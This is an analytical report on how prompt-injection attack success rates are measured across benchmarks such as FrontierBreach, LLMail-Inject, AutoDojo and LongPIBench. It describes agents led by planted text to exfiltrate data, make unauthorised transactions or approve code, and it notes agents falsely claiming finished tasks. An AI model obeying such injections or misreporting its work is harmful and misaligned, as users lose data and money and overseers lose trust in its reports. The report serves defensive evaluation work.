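The percentages include only runs in which the agent found the message board. The first three models found it at least 96 per cent of the time, but GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the GPT-6 family, found it only 76 per cent. The table therefore excludes about a quarter of Luna's runs, in which the attack failed because the agent never found the board.

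GPT-5.6 Sol followed the planted instructions in 52 per cent of these runs, although its average ASR in OpenAI's indirect injection test was 3.77 per cent. A model can therefore do much worse in a single scenario than on average. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the message-board scenario to make the model follow planted instructions, so the 52 per cent figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

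### A safeguard that helped one model far more than another

Another OpenAI test measures the effect of a confirmation policy, a set of instructions telling agents when to stop and ask for the user's approval. The agents work in realistic email, messaging, sales and project management applications, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Each task has a safe solution. OpenAI ran the agents with and without the policy.

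The test measures the agents' own mistakes rather than their response to an attacker, so the results are not ASRs. But many developers also use this safeguard against injection. The table shows how often selected harmful outcomes occurred.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
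| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy prevented about four fifths of unauthorised transactions but little more than a third of data leaks. With Astra, it made little difference overall. Data leaks were 0.2 points more common with the policy, but that could easily be chance. A developer who tested the policy only on Astra might drop it, then switch to a cheaper model that is more vulnerable without it.

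The policy also has a drawback that these figures don't include. Each request for approval interrupts the user, and people who see many requests may start approving them without reading.

### Google: an adaptive attack on an email assistant

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's own tests, which include automated attackers and scenarios in which the attacker tries to exfiltrate data. One attacker, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), generates many attacks, discards those that fail and develops the most promising ones further. It needs no knowledge of the model's internals.

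In an email scenario, TAP succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5, according to SecurityWeek. Google had begun training its models on such attacks, but the two generations differ in other ways, so the training may not account for the whole drop. Both models are much older than Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The figures are not comparable with OpenAI's average over many environments because they come from one application and an attacker that keeps revising its attacks.

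Google says it continues to look for new attacks on Workspace, its suite of office applications, through internal and external programmes. PromptArmor, an outside firm, has published figures for the newer Gemini 4 models.

### FrontierBreach: attacks hidden in professional work

PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, published *FrontierBreach* in November 2026. The benchmark tests agents on long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. It takes the tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and automatically adds attacks modelled on ones the company has found in real products.

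The attackers' goals include stealing data, installing ransomware (which locks a victim's files until they pay) and tampering with systems. As in AgentDojo, fixed checks determine whether an attack achieved its goal. PromptArmor analyses the results by model, industry and attack objective.

The table shows the ASRs of 11 of the 22 models, with PromptArmor's 95 per cent margins.

| Model | Developer | ASR | Margin |
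|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
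| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The first 21 models that PromptArmor tested averaged 34.9 per cent, not counting Gemini 4 Carbon, which was added later. Newer models were often safer than their predecessors, with Grok improving the most, but Kimi K3.1 Pro did clearly worse than Kimi K3. The order of the best models is less certain. For example, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 differ by less than either model's margin of error.

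All 22 published rates are multiples of 1/210, so each probably comes from 210 results. PromptArmor labels them "k=5". If this means five runs of each test, the benchmark has 42 test cases, and the difference between Astra and Fable 5.2 is 16 successful runs against 21. (If it means that an attack had five chances to succeed, there were 210 cases and the ASR for a single attempt would be lower.)

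With only 42 cases, the printed margins would be too narrow for judging how a model would do on other tasks. They are close to those for 210 independent results, but five runs of the same attack on the same task tend to have similar outcomes. In the extreme case, where all five runs always agree, the margin for a model with an ASR of 50 per cent would be about 15 points rather than 7. Comparisons between industries would be weaker still, because each industry would have only a few cases.

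### How FrontierBreach compares with the contest

The largest difference that both FrontierBreach and the Gray Swan benchmark measure is between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The ASR fell from 33.3 per cent for Sol to 7.6 per cent for Astra in FrontierBreach, and from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent in OpenAI's Gray Swan test. Astra's two rates are close partly by coincidence, because the benchmarks use different tasks and the Gray Swan rate counts any success within 15 attempts.

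The agreement is useful because OpenAI benefits commercially from a low ASR for its newest model, while a security firm benefits from showing that customers still need protection. PromptArmor presents its high ASRs as a strength of the benchmark and says that no other known benchmark has produced a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. This is a good reason to use FrontierBreach to find weaknesses, but it gives little reason to treat its rates as typical of the attacks a company will receive.

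The two benchmarks' results are less consistent for Opus 5. Its ASR is lower than Astra's in the Gray Swan results that the developers report, but slightly higher in FrontierBreach. The first difference may reflect different settings, and the second is within the margins of error, so neither establishes which model is safer.

The sources of the attacks also differ. Contestants in the IPI Arena can invent new kinds of attack and have an incentive to persist, but many of their attacks may never appear outside a contest. FrontierBreach starts from attacks on real products, so its attacks are more realistic, but its automatic pipeline can only vary what PromptArmor's researchers have already found.

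### What outsiders cannot check

Publishing a working attack helps attackers as well as researchers. OpenAI gives this reason for releasing only a summary of its internal safeguards report on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The report covers biological and cyber misuse, but the same reasoning applies to defences against prompt injection. Benchmark developers also withhold attacks so that companies can't train their models to pass the test, as with b3.

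These are good reasons to withhold the attacks, but withholding them makes low ASRs hard to interpret. Outsiders can't tell whether a rate of zero comes from a strong model or from weak attacks. They also can't check whether the attacks resemble the model's training data, which matters especially when the same automated attacker supplies both.

If a tester doesn't publish its scenarios, a company can't easily judge whether the results apply to its own product. "Browser use", for example, could mean reading one page or spending an hour logged in to a user's accounts. The company also needs to know what the test counted as a success.

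If the safeguards are secret, customers can't tell whether their product will have the same protection. A company that uses the model through an API may not get the classifiers and approval steps that protect the developer's applications. Outsiders also can't measure how often an unpublished safeguard would block their users' legitimate work unless the developer gives them access to it.

Much of this information would be of little use to attackers. A developer could publish the number of scenarios, a short description of each, the scoring rule, the number of attempts and the results with each safeguard on and off, while keeping the text of the attacks private. Anthropic came fairly close to this for Opus 4.6 by reporting results separately by application, number of attempts and use of safeguards.

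Independent testers can check the rest under controlled conditions. When OpenAI tested for jailbreaks, it gave four private organisations an interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. The testers could look for weak points more systematically than an ordinary customer could. OpenAI asked them to submit the full record of their attacks so that it could reproduce and fix what they found. The same arrangement would work for prompt injection if the testers could also publish their ASRs and the conditions under which they measured them.

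## What the different success rates count

An attack success rate (ASR) means little unless the tester says what was counted. Gandalf counts a success when a player finds the password, however many prompts that takes, while the CISPA study counts success for each model reply. The table compares seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it counts | What counts as success | What decides | How it averages |
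|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon | One attack on one application | Text overlap with the instructions above 0.8 | Overlap formula | Mean of the best attack in each category |
| Gandalf | One player's session at one level | The player enters the password | Comparison with the real password | Share of sessions that fail |
| *LLMail-Inject* | One email, or one team at one sub-level | The email passes all four stages | Program that reads the tool call | Share of emails, or share of the teams that tried |
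| b3 | One model reply | Partial credit from 0 to 1 | Scoring rules, plus a model judge at L3 | Mean for each application and level, then the mean of those |
| CISPA study | One query | The reply addresses the injected task and doesn't refuse it | Model judge | Share of all queries |
| AutoDojo | One user task paired with one attacker's goal | The agent carries out the attacker's task | Program that checks the simulated application | Share of all pairs |
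| FrontierBreach | Probably one run of a test | The attack achieves its goal | Fixed checks | Share of all runs |

Raccoon's three susceptibility scores, Gandalf's attacker failure rate, LLMail-Inject's team success rate and b3's vulnerability score all summarise the counts in the second column. None of them describes the model alone. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the same model gets a different rate if the tester changes the attacks, the scoring rule or the sample.

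### One attempt or one attacker

The attack success rate per attempt can be far below the rate per attacker, as in Gandalf. If ten attackers make 20 attempts each and four of them succeed once each, the rate is 2 per cent per attempt and 40 per cent per attacker.

If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

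$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With a 2 per cent chance per attempt, 50 attempts give $1-0.98^{50}$, or about 64 per cent.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose attacks always succeed against one application in 50 and never against the other 49. The ASR per attempt is still 2 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 50 attempts on a randomly chosen application succeeds is also only 2 per cent. Anthropic's computer-use test of Claude Opus 4.6 showed a milder version of this pattern. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. If attempts had been independent, at least one of 20 would have succeeded in 98 per cent of cases, but the rate was only 78.6 per cent even after 200 attempts, evidently because every attempt failed in some scenarios.

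Learning has the opposite effect. Contestants in LLMail-Inject revised their emails after each failure, so a late attempt usually had a better chance than an early one. The contest's data also show how much attackers and targets differ. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, the standard deviation of the number of failures before the first success would be about the same as the mean. *LLMail-Inject* reports a standard deviation of 426 against Prompt Shields, nearly five times the mean of 89. The standard deviation was more than three times the mean for TaskTracker and almost twice the mean for the LLM judge.

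A developer can't calculate the risk from 50 attempts using the attack success rate (ASR) for one. Evaluators have to make the 50 attempts and report that number with the ASR. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises a published comparison of two jailbreak methods that scored 0.89 and 0.31. The first method had 392 chances to get a successful reply to each request, while the second had one. With 392 replies, even a 1 per cent chance per reply gives a 98 per cent chance of at least one success.

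Their own experiment shows that the average for one attempt can hide a change in risk. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 models 49 times each, at different settings for how random the replies were. The ASR for a single reply stayed near 20 per cent at all but the most random settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness, because more requests that had almost never worked now worked occasionally.

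### The average attack or the worst

In Raccoon's tests of GPT-4-1106 without a defence, the best single attack extracted the instructions of 99 per cent of applications, while the best attacks from each category averaged 54 per cent. The higher figure matters more to a developer whose attackers can look up which attacks work. The average is better for comparing models because it depends less on a single prompt that happens to work well on one of them.

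A worst-case score also rises with the number of attacks tested, partly by chance. If all 42 of Raccoon's single attacks had a true ASR of 30 per cent and their results varied independently, the best would score about 37 per cent on 197 applications. Testers can remove this bias by choosing the best attack on one set of applications and measuring its ASR on another.

Raccoon's worst-case score is the attack success rate (ASR) of the single most successful attack when used against every application, so it can understate the risk from an attacker who tries several. If two attacks each work on a different half of the applications, the worst-case score is 50 per cent, but an attacker who tries both succeeds against every application.

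In AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker plants one text, such as a hotel review, without knowing which users' agents will read it or what those users will ask. The attacker therefore can't choose an attack for each target, so the paper's procedure scores each text by how many different user requests it hijacks. An average over requests is the right measure for such an attacker.

### Partial and complete success

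LLMail-Inject recorded how far each email got, so the same submissions can produce very different success rates depending on which stage counts as success. The table uses the 370,724 submissions from the first phase.

| Criterion | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model calls the email tool, whether or not a defence detects the attack | 41,200 | 11.1% |
| The model calls it with the right details, whether or not a defence detects the attack | 24,400 | 6.6% |
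| The model calls it and no defence detects the attack | 7,200 | 1.9% |
| The same, with the right address | 6,100 | 1.6% |
| The same, with the right address and content (end-to-end success) | 3,000 | 0.8% |

The first row matches the 41,173 "successful" submissions in Cheng and Tsao's replay, which suggests that they counted every call to the email tool, including those a defence had caught.

End-to-end success best measures the damage a given set of attacks would do. Partial success gives earlier warning, because an attacker whose email reached the wrong address may need only a small correction. *LivePI* (2026) reports both. A model judge decides first whether the agent took concrete steps towards the attacker's goal and then whether it reached the goal. *ASPI* (2026) treats ambiguous cases as failures but counts an attack as successful if the agent carried out any part of the goal, so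 its rates would be higher than LLMail-Inject's for the same behaviour.

### Programs, text overlap and model judges

A program that checks what an agent did gives the same verdict every time for the same actions, regardless of how the agent words its reply. However, it detects only the outcomes its programmer expected. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection, uses programs to check the agent's tool calls and the emails it sent. A check that crashes counts as false, so a crash in an attack check can lower the ASR but not raise it.

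Some outcomes depend on the meaning of a text, which is hard to check with fixed rules. For these, *Beyond Instruction Override* extracts the relevant part, such as the body of one email, asks a model a yes-or-no question about it three times, and takes the majority answer. This protects against an occasional wrong answer but not against a mistake the model makes consistently.

Text overlap is easy to compute and repeatable, but it misses leaks in different words. This affects some of Raccoon's own attacks, because its translation and obfuscation categories include requests for the instructions in another language or in code. If a model complied, it would reveal all of its instructions, but the overlap score would be close to zero. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) reports the share of tokens recovered alongside two pass-or-fail measures. In one of its examples, the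 reply contained 22 per cent of the prompt's tokens and failed both measures, but still revealed the question that the application had to answer.

Classifiers and model judges can recognise meaning, but they differ in what they count as a successful attack. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 replies to harmful requests, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. One of the researchers had labelled 48 replies, or 4.6 per cent, as successful attacks. The table shows the errors of four evaluators against those labels.

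| Evaluator | Successes missed | Failures counted as successes | Resulting ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation's total is within one percentage point of the human figure because its missed successes and false positives nearly cancelled out. It detected 13 of the 48 successes. It missed many fake news stories because it has no category for misinformation, and it wrongly flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Its labels also gave Llama 3 a higher attack success rate than Llama 2 (7.7 per cent against 3.5), while the human labels showed little difference.

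The ASR also depends on the cutoff for success. When a model judge rated harm from 1 to 5, the ASR was 4.6 per cent if ratings of 3 or more counted and 1.3 per cent if only 5s did. These were jailbreak tests with a single human annotator, and harm is harder to define than an action such as sending an email. But the CISPA study's criterion also leaves room for disagreement.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors change the measured rate. If the true rate is $\alpha$, the judge recognises a share $\text{TPR}$ of the successes and wrongly accepts a share $\text{FPR}$ of the failures, then on average

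$$\text{measured ASR} = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

In one example, two systems have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 0.5, and the judge is 80 per cent accurate on both. On the first system, the judge counts 90 per cent of successful attacks and 30 per cent of failed attacks as successful, so the measured ASR is 0.60. On the second, it counts 76 per cent of successful attacks and 16 per cent of failed attacks as successful, so the measured ASR is 0.46. The second system therefore appears much safer, although both are equally vulnerable.

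False positives inflate the measured success rate most when few attacks succeed, as with a strong defence. If a judge recognises every success but also accepts 2 per cent of the failures, a true rate of 1 per cent is measured as about 3 per cent. In *PISmith* (2026), a study of automated prompt injection, human annotators agreed with the model judge on 196 of 200 cases, and in the other four the judge had counted a partial or ambiguous result as a success. *PISmith* gives 2 per cent as an upper limit on the false-positive rate, but in this sample it is a lower limit, because the rate divides the four errors by the number of failed attacks rather than by all 200 cases. If half of the attacks had failed, the rate would be 4 per cent.

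### When the attacker's goal comes true without an attack

An application sometimes does what an attacker wants with no attacker involved. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, August 2026) measures how often this happens in four applications that read long documents: one reviews research papers, one screens résumés, one reviews code and one summarises email.

In code review, the attacker wants the model to approve a change to a program. GPT-4o approved 27 per cent of the changes with no attack present and the same percentage when an injected instruction told it to approve them, so there is no sign that the instruction had any effect. A different attack, which posed as a message from someone in authority, raised the rate to 89 per cent.

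The baseline depends on the attacker's goal. Any code reviewer approves some changes, but a summariser is very unlikely to add the attacker's link by accident, and GPT-4o never did. Averaged over the four applications, the baseline was 8 per cent for GPT-5.6 and 10 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 61 and 98 per cent under the authority attack.

Subtracting the baseline gives a rough measure of an attack's effect, which is 62 points for GPT-4o in code review. The measure is rough because an attack can also backfire and make the model reject a change it would have approved. Comparing the two replies for each document would show how many decisions changed in each direction.

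Testers need to measure a new baseline for every defence, because a defence can change the model's answers even when there is no attack. When Liu and colleagues added a warning to the code reviewer's instructions, Llama 3.1 8B approved 29 per cent of the clean changes, up from 13 per cent. Some of the approvals counted as successful attacks on the defended reviewer would therefore be due to the warning.

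### Why a low rate needs a utility figure

A code reviewer that approves twice as many changes may be worse at its job even when no one attacks it. The ASR can't measure this drop in performance. In an extreme case from LongPIBench, a small classifier detected every attack in all four applications but also flagged every clean document, so an application that blocked everything it flagged would never process any documents.

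Defences often do damage that is easy to miss. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that defences rejected harmless inputs because of a particular word, topic or instruction position. High rejection rates for attacks hid these failures. Yet Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on attack testing and found that only 3 measured utility.

Utility scores need a reliable check as well. Agents sometimes report finishing a task when they haven't, and model judges often accept these reports as true. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), no judge exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 (0.5 is chance) at separating false claims of success from true ones on one benchmark, even with a full specification of the task. If a defence blocks a payment and the agent still reports that it paid, a model judge may record no loss of utility, whereas AgentDojo's programs would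 detect that the money had not moved.

### Sampling error in each cell

Testers who report a separate attack success rate (ASR) for each combination of application and defence have fewer attempts behind each rate, so each estimate is less precise. Suppose a benchmark makes 3,000 attempts and 20 per cent succeed. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the pooled ASR runs from 18.6 to 21.5 per cent. Splitting the attempts equally among 30 combinations leaves 100 for each. For a combination with 20 successes, the interval runs from 13.3 to 28.9 per cent.

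The interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts, so halving its width takes four times as many. The difference between two cells is less certain than either cell's rate. With 100 attempts in each cell and ASRs near 20 per cent, a gap of less than about 11 points could easily be chance. For this reason, LongPIBench, whose main dataset has 100 documents per application, warns against drawing conclusions from small differences.

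A measured success rate of zero is especially easy to misread. Kaur calculates that it takes 299 attempts without a success to rule out a true rate of 1 per cent with less than a 5 per cent risk of error. In a cell with 100 attempts, an application with a true ASR of 1 per cent would show no successes 37 per cent of the time.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, so they often understate the real uncertainty, as with FrontierBreach's repeated runs. In AutoDojo, the same planted text can appear in several of the 389 cases, and a well-written one may succeed in most of the cases where it appears.

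A confidence interval also does not cover differences in how the tester ran the experiment. For the authority attack on undefended Llama 3.1 8B in email summaries, LongPIBench reports an ASR of 70 per cent in its comparison of attacks and 97 per cent in its comparison of defences. The settings appear to be the same, and the 27-point gap is far too large to be sampling error with 100 documents.

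## What a grid of scenarios and defences shows, and where it misleads

Even when two tests count success the same way, an average over many cells can hide what a developer needs to know. This is a reason to report each cell separately.

1. A developer runs one application on one model with one set of defences, and so needs the attack success rate (ASR) for that cell.
2. If a defence lowered the ASR by the same amount everywhere, the developer could work out the cell from averages for the application, the model and the defence.
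3. In practice, a defence's effect often depends on the scenario, the model or the attack.
4. A pooled score then can't predict the ASR in the developer's own application, and may favour the wrong model or defence.

### Two models with the same pooled score

The figures in this table are invented.

| Model | No defence | With defence | Change | Pooled ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0% | −60 points | 30% |
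| B | 30% | 30% | 0 points | 30% |

The pooled scores are equal, but a developer who will use the defence should choose A, and one who won't should choose B. Statisticians call this an interaction. Its size is the difference between the two changes:

$$(0-60)-(30-30) = -60 \text{ points}$$

An interaction of zero would mean that the defence changed both models' ASRs by the same amount.

Separate averages for each model and each defence level don't show how well the defence works on each model. Both models have an average ASR of 30 per cent, and the average across models is 45 per cent without the defence and 15 per cent with it. From these averages, a developer would expect either model to have an ASR of 15 per cent with the defence, but the true rates are 0 and 30 per cent.

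The pooled score also depends on the mix of tests. If a share $w$ of the attempts face no defence, A's pooled ASR is $60w$ per cent, while B's stays at 30 per cent. A therefore looks safer than B when $w$ is below a half and less safe when it is above.

The size of an interaction depends on whether one compares points or ratios. A defence that stops half of all attacks lowers an ASR of 60 per cent by 30 points and an ASR of 10 per cent by 5 points. The interaction is 25 points, although the defence stops the same share of attacks in both cases. A reversed ranking is firmer evidence of an interaction because it appears on either measure.

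Interactions are also hard to measure precisely, because each estimate combines the errors of four cells. With 100 independent attempts per cell and ASRs near 20 per cent, an interaction of less than about 16 points could easily be due to chance. For a gap between two cells, the threshold is 11 points. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a gap between two cells takes twice as many attempts per cell.

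### Evidence that the cells differ

The seven benchmarks provide four kinds of evidence against relying on a pooled score.

- Rankings of models can reverse. Under compound attacks in Raccoon, GPT-4-1106 was the most exposed model without a defence and the least exposed with one.
- Rankings of defences can reverse. SecAlign let through fewer attacks than StruQ on laboratory tasks but far more on real application prompts, as Cui and colleagues found.
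- Some scenarios stay exposed under every filter. When AutoDojo's users left the choice of action to outside content, adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded about half the time against PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter alike.
- Some defences hold only against static attacks. PIGuard stopped all of AutoDojo's static attacks but not its adaptive ones.

An exposed scenario needs its own result even when scenario and defence don't interact, because a filter could help every task equally and still leave the riskiest ones too dangerous to use.

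The best attack can also depend on the defence. Ma and colleagues tested AutoDojo and four earlier adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini with the same budget. AutoDojo did best with no defence, at 52.4 per cent compared with 23.1 for the runner-up, and against PIGuard, at 28.0 compared with 18.1. One of the earlier attacks did better against DRIFT, so a test that used only AutoDojo would have made DRIFT look safer than it was.

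Defences that restrict an agent's actions did well on all five models in AutoDojo, but they may do badly on smaller ones. Several have the agent's own model write the rules that ordinary code then enforces. *CapLite* (Nakayama, 2026) tested such defences on 15 open models, 13 of them with between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. The rules let attacks through on 14 of the models with Progent, 13 with IPIGuard and 11 with DRIFT, though these counts don't show how often the attacks worked. CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68 per cent of episodes. Nakayama also proposes a rival defence, but the results still give developers a good reason to test Progent or DRIFT on the model they intend to use.

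### When one score is enough

The main counter-evidence comes from b3, where mostly the same models ranked best and worst at all three defence levels. In the later version of the paper, which added newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 came first overall and at each level. The order also changed little when Bazinska and colleagues scored each combination of application and level by its most successful attack instead of the average.

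A developer choosing a model for several applications could use b3's total score to rank models roughly by how well they resist attacks. The score does not measure how often attacks would succeed in any one application, and b3's rankings varied by type of task.

One score is enough to choose between two models if one of them is at least as safe as the other in every cell, because any weighted average will then rank that model as safer or tie the two. But confirming this requires testing both models in every cell first.

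A pooled score can also estimate a company's overall risk if its weights match the attacks the company receives. Suppose 70 per cent of attacks target a summariser with an ASR of 2 per cent, and 30 per cent target an email assistant with an ASR of 40 per cent. The overall rate is

$$0.7\times2 + 0.3\times40 = 13.4 \text{ per cent}$$

If attackers learn that the email assistant is easier to attack and all move to it, the rate rises to 40 per cent, although neither application has changed.

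### Defence levels are not a common scale

The word "level" suggests steps of increasing strength, but the benchmarks build their levels in different ways.

| Benchmark | Levels | How they relate |
|---|---|---|
| Raccoon | 2 | No defence, and an average over 14 defensive texts |
| Gandalf | 6 | Some levels add a check, one replaces the prompt, and the last combines the strong prompt with both checks |
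| LLMail-Inject, first phase | 5 | Four single defences and a combination, with no undefended level |
| b3 | 3 | L2 replaces L1's prompt and may add data, while L3 adds a judge to L1 |
| CISPA study | 7 | No defence and six alternatives |
| AutoDojo | 11 | No defence and ten alternatives |

A higher number need not mean a stronger defence, since b3's L3 drops L2's fuller prompt.

An average over defence levels depends on which defences the designers included. On GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo's ten defences have an average adaptive ASR of 23 per cent. If the team had added two more versions of Spotlighting with the same ASR as the first, the average would have risen to 27 per cent without any defence becoming worse.

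Most grids also leave out combinations that a developer might want. Gandalf has three options for the prompt (none, weak or strong), and each of its two checks can be on or off. That makes $3\times2\times2=12$ possible configurations, of which the game tests six. None of the six combines the strong prompt with just one check, so a developer who already has that prompt can't tell from the game which check to add first.

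b3's L2 and the second phase of LLMail-Inject also change several things at once, which hides the effect of each change.

Comparisons can also mislead when defences are tuned unequally, as with Gandalf's strong prompt and its less developed LLM checker. A defence can also do badly, or misleadingly well, because it doesn't suit the test's format. *Heads of Security* (2026) tested SecAlign on InjecAgent, a benchmark for agents with tools, and found that the prompt's layout and the scoring rule had a large effect on the ASR. In most settings, at least 90 per cent of SecAlign's outputs were invalid. In one, 95 of 100 outputs were invalid and one of the other five carried out the attack, so the ASR was 1 per cent of all cases but 20 per cent of the valid ones. Neither figure is much use to a developer, because the first mostly reflects unusable outputs and the second rests on five cases.

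### Some cells receive a weaker test

Comparisons between cells in the grid are fair only if the attacks on each are about equally strong. The selection of attackers in LLMail-Inject and Gandalf did not ensure this.

Automated attackers can have a similar bias because they learn from their successes, so they improve most easily where some attacks already work. In the adaptive test described in *RAISED*, the attacking program received no signal to help it distinguish promising attempts from hopeless ones. A grid tested this way may exaggerate the difference between weak and strong defences.

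Sometimes the agent never encounters the attack. *MobileProbe* (2026) tested agents that operate phone apps, with attacks placed at fixed points chosen by experts. Two of the agents did not encounter the attack in 12.0 and 13.3 per cent of runs. For GUI-Owl, a small model that runs on the phone and often strays from the expected path, the figure was 22.9 per cent.

Suppose the most reliable of these agents and GUI-Owl both had an ASR of 20 per cent over all runs. Dividing by the share of runs in which the agent saw the attack gives

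$$\frac{20}{0.880}\approx22.7 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{20}{0.771}\approx25.9$$

GUI-Owl would then look as safe as the other agent, even though it obeyed more often when it saw the attack. Getting lost gives an agent some protection, but the agent would lose that protection if it navigated better.

A larger grid also leaves fewer strong attacks for each cell. LLMail-Inject's first phase drew 370,724 submissions, an average of about 9,300 for each of its 40 sub-levels, but only about 3,000 succeeded end to end, an average of 75 per sub-level. Bazinska and colleagues limited b3 to ten applications so that they could collect strong attacks for each one, and they still selected only seven per application and level. With twice as many applications and the same number of players, each application would have received about half as many attempts. If the attacks were weaker as a result, the larger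 benchmark could be less informative.

### Attack properties that benchmarks rarely combine

A grid can include many applications and defences and still test only one kind of attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies indirect injections by nine properties, each with two forms. It classifies each attack together with the user's task and the application, because the same sentence can be an attack in one setting and a legitimate instruction in another.

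| Property | More common form | Less common form |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One the system treats as untrusted | One the system trusts |
| Number of parts | The whole attack in one place | Split across several inputs |
| Visibility | Visible to the user | Hidden from the user |
| Readability | Readable as it stands | Needs translating or decoding |
| Condition | None | Takes effect only under a stated condition |
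| Lasting change | None | Changes the agent's memory or settings |
| Topic | Unrelated to the user's task | Related to the user's task |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only the details or the reply |
| User's task | The attacker means to disrupt it | The attacker means it to succeed |

The nine properties form 36 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations:

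$$\binom{9}{2}\times2^2 = 144$$

Chang and colleagues looked for these 144 combinations in nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo and LLMail-Inject, and found 19 (13 per cent) that none of the benchmarks tests. Fifteen of the 19 are among the 36 combinations that pair two less common forms, and the other four are among the remaining 108.

The gaps arise partly because a benchmark designed around one rare property often uses the common form of the other properties. Sleeper Memory, for example, tests attacks that plant false memories in an agent, but the attacks are unconditional. Filling such gaps can take a lot of work. Encoding an existing attack is easy, but testing a lasting change requires an agent with a memory and at least one later task.

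The number of attacks in a benchmark is a poor guide to its coverage. LLMail-Inject has 208,095 unique attacks, but all of them belong to four scenarios, which determine the attacker's goal and intended effect. In principle, six well-chosen attacks could include all 144 combinations, if every combination were feasible. Coverage is also a low standard, because one example is enough to count a combination as covered but far from enough to estimate an attack success rate.

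To see whether the gaps matter, Chang and colleagues paired each of 40 user tasks from AgentDojo's office suite with a randomly chosen attack. A language model rewrote each case so that the attack had a condition, was related to the user's task and changed only content. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Defence | Original cases | Rewritten cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 40 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
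| MELON, which compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's request | 0 of 40 | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Small classifier | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| Language model that removes suspected injections | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 (7.5%) |
| CaMeL | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

No attack succeeded against the undefended agent in the original cases, so it looked perfectly safe, and the defences looked equally good. In the rewritten cases, seven attacks succeeded without a defence. That increase is unlikely to be chance, but 40 cases are too few to rank most of the defences on security. They differed more clearly in utility, as the agent completed 40 per cent of user tasks in the rewritten cases with the small classifier, 90 per cent with the language model filter and 27.5 per cent with CaMeL.

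The experiment shows that the original cases missed a weakness. We cannot tell which change exposed it, because the rewriting changed three properties at once and could also alter the user's task.

### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

Many of the attacks in a large set may be near-copies. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) reports that most existing benchmarks cover only a few outside services and repeat the same attack text from run to run.

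Including many versions of one technique can distort a pooled score. Suppose a set has 1,000 attacks, and 900 of them are versions of one technique that a defence always stops. The other 100 use ten different techniques, each of which succeeds half the time. The pooled ASR is 5 per cent, but the average over the 11 techniques is about 45 per cent.

Near-copies also make confidence intervals too narrow. If $n$ attacks fall into groups of $m$ near-copies, and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the set is worth about

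$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent attacks. With 1,000 attacks in groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 20.

A study that Zorz (2026) described in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests that repetition can also weaken training. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75 per cent of the tasks, with 7,132 working attacks, and RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent, with 4,282.

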